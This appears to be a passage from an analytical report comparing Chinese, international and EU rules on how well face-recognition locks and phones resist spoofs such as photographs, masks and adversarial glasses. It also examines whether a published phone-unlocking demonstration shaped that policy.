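Until 2026, Chinese lock standards did not require any resistance to fake faces. The national standard of 2008 did not mention biometrics, according to 中华网's *智能锁新国标C级认证落地，谁拿到了家庭安防的“最高通行证”？* (2026). An industry standard of 2019 set limits for errors such as false acceptance but had no requirement on spoofs. Shenzhen's market regulator included locks with face recognition in its inspection rules, *智能门锁产品质量监督抽查实施规范* (2024), but relied on these two standards, so a lock could evidently pass inspection without being tested with a photograph.

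The new standard, GB 21556.2-2025, took effect on 1 March 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security. It sorts locks into grades A, B and C, all of which may go on sale. According to 中华网, grades A and B cover flat fakes such as photographs and video, while grade C adds silicone masks and model heads. Grade C locks also need a certified security chip, and digital signatures must protect their software and electronic keys.

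This improves on the earlier rules by making a basic check against photographs compulsory. However, printed glasses do not fit neatly into the grades, because they are flat but worn on a living face. The 3D-printed pieces of face from the 2023 tests are closer to grade C's masks, but a laboratory that tests only ordinary masks would not learn how a lock responds to these pieces.

Few manufacturers had announced grade C results by September 2026. 中华网 names four models from the brand 青稞, the first of which passed on 9 March, and one from 国民科技. The article promotes 青稞, so its praise for the brand deserves little weight. According to the article, most of the products fooled by flat fakes were made under the old standards. The locks in the April test may have been too, since the test took place only weeks after the new standard began, but the accounts do not give the date when the locks were made.

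A separate voluntary standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2024), covers the cybersecurity of smart locks and took effect in April 2025. These rules apply to locks, and none of the Chinese measures described here requires a phone to pass a spoof test before it goes on sale.

### What the international tests measure

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing biometric systems against presentation attacks. It separates the liveness check from the system as a whole. For one kind of object, the first measure is

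APCER = attacks that the liveness check classifies as live / all attacks with that kind of object

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that the check wrongly classifies as attacks. A system could reduce APCER to zero by rejecting everybody, so the two rates should be read together. For the complete system, the standard uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR, which counts an attack only if it passes the check and the system also matches it to the target.

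The 2023 tests of 3D-printed face pieces show the difference between APCER, which measures errors in the liveness check alone, and IAPAR, which measures how often an attack gets past the whole system. One online liveness service accepted 46 of 50, an APCER of 92 per cent. The device S-1, which checked both liveness and identity, accepted 23 of 50 pairs, an IAPAR of 46 per cent. A vendor that reports only APCER can make a product look better or worse than it is.

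The standard defines how to count and report results, but it sets no pass mark and does not specify which objects a laboratory must use. Vendors sometimes advertise "Level 1" or "Level 2" compliance, but test laboratories, not ISO, devised those levels. The same series defines a presentation attack broadly enough to include computed glasses, so a laboratory can test them under the standard, but it can also leave them out and still follow the standard.

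Adversarial glasses cost more to test than photographs, which gives laboratories a reason to leave them out. A photograph of an enrolled person works the same way whoever holds it, so 15 enrolled people need 15 photographs. Adversarial glasses also depend on the wearer, so a laboratory testing five wearers against 15 enrolled people would have to compute and print 75 pairs. It would also have to choose a substitute model to compute them, and a poor choice could make a weak product look secure.

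The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has certified biometric components since 2018. An accredited laboratory measures false acceptance, false rejection and resistance to spoofs. The first version of the requirements allowed at most one false acceptance in 10,000 and a 20 per cent success rate for each kind of spoof, and later versions are stricter. Because the limit applies to each kind separately, a good result against photographs cannot offset a poor one against masks. The examples for faces include printed photographs, pictures and video on a screen, and paper masks, but not patterns computed against a recognition model. With an IAPAR of 46 per cent, S-1 would have failed even the original limit, but only if the laboratory had chosen to test it with the 3D-printed pieces.

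The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs comparative tests instead of certifying products. In September 2023 it published results for 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers, tested against nine kinds of attack. The algorithms received ordinary images, with no depth or infrared data, and could not prompt the person to move. The results are therefore more relevant to 2D face unlock than to Face ID. Some algorithms detected two or three kinds of attack well, but none detected all nine. The attacks NIST described were physical disguises and copies, not patterns computed to fool a model.

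Success against familiar spoofs evidently did not carry over to others within NIST's own set, which is a reason for caution about glasses. NIST discusses adversarial examples separately, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which defines terms and surveys defences but does not score face recognition products.

### The robustness clause in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a category that expressly includes adversarial examples. Glasses printed with a pattern computed to fool face recognition fall into this category. The article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or require a particular test, so technical standards have to supply those details.

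The duty depends on whether a system is high-risk, and Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on biometrics includes remote identification, in which a system searches for a person among many, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Act's recitals list unlocking a device, using a service and entering premises as examples of this one-to-one verification.

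A police camera system that searches a crowd would therefore fall under Article 15, but this entry would not bring a phone's lock screen under it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which would not affect systems that the list excludes.

The Act's exclusion of one-to-one verification makes sense if the aim is to protect fundamental rights, because a phone that checks its owner's face at the owner's request does not put a crowd under surveillance. The exclusion is odd from a security standpoint, because impersonation is the main threat to these systems, and a successful attack can open a phone, a bank account or a door. Lawmakers evidently ranked systems by the harm they do to the people they scan rather than by what an intruder gains from fooling them.

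The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may fill part of the gap. It covers connected products, including phones and smart locks, and requires manufacturers to protect them from unauthorised access. Most of its duties start in December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. As with the Chinese reporting rules, it is unclear whether a model's response to a printed pattern counts as a vulnerability. The law sets no spoof acceptance rate, so Android's biometric classes remain the more specific test for phones.

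### Whether the demonstration influenced policy

Legal texts rarely cite individual experiments, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence against influence. The dates are better evidence, since China's industry ministry had published a draft of the vulnerability rules in June 2019. The market regulator had opened locks with photographs at about the same time, which gave officials a reason, independent of RealAI's work, to regulate spoofing.

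The privacy rules also had earlier causes. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had made face recognition compulsory for season-ticket holders. China's legislature published a first draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020, and Guo won part of his case the next month. In March 2021 state television showed shops scanning customers' faces without telling them, a practice the Supreme People's Court criticized when it presented its interpretation.

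RealAI may still have had some influence through expert advice or work on standards. It is unclear whether the company or Tsinghua helped draft any of the standards described here. If they did, they could have been invited to do so because of the attacks on face recognition that Jun Zhu's group had published since 2019, as easily as because of the unlocking of the 19 phones.
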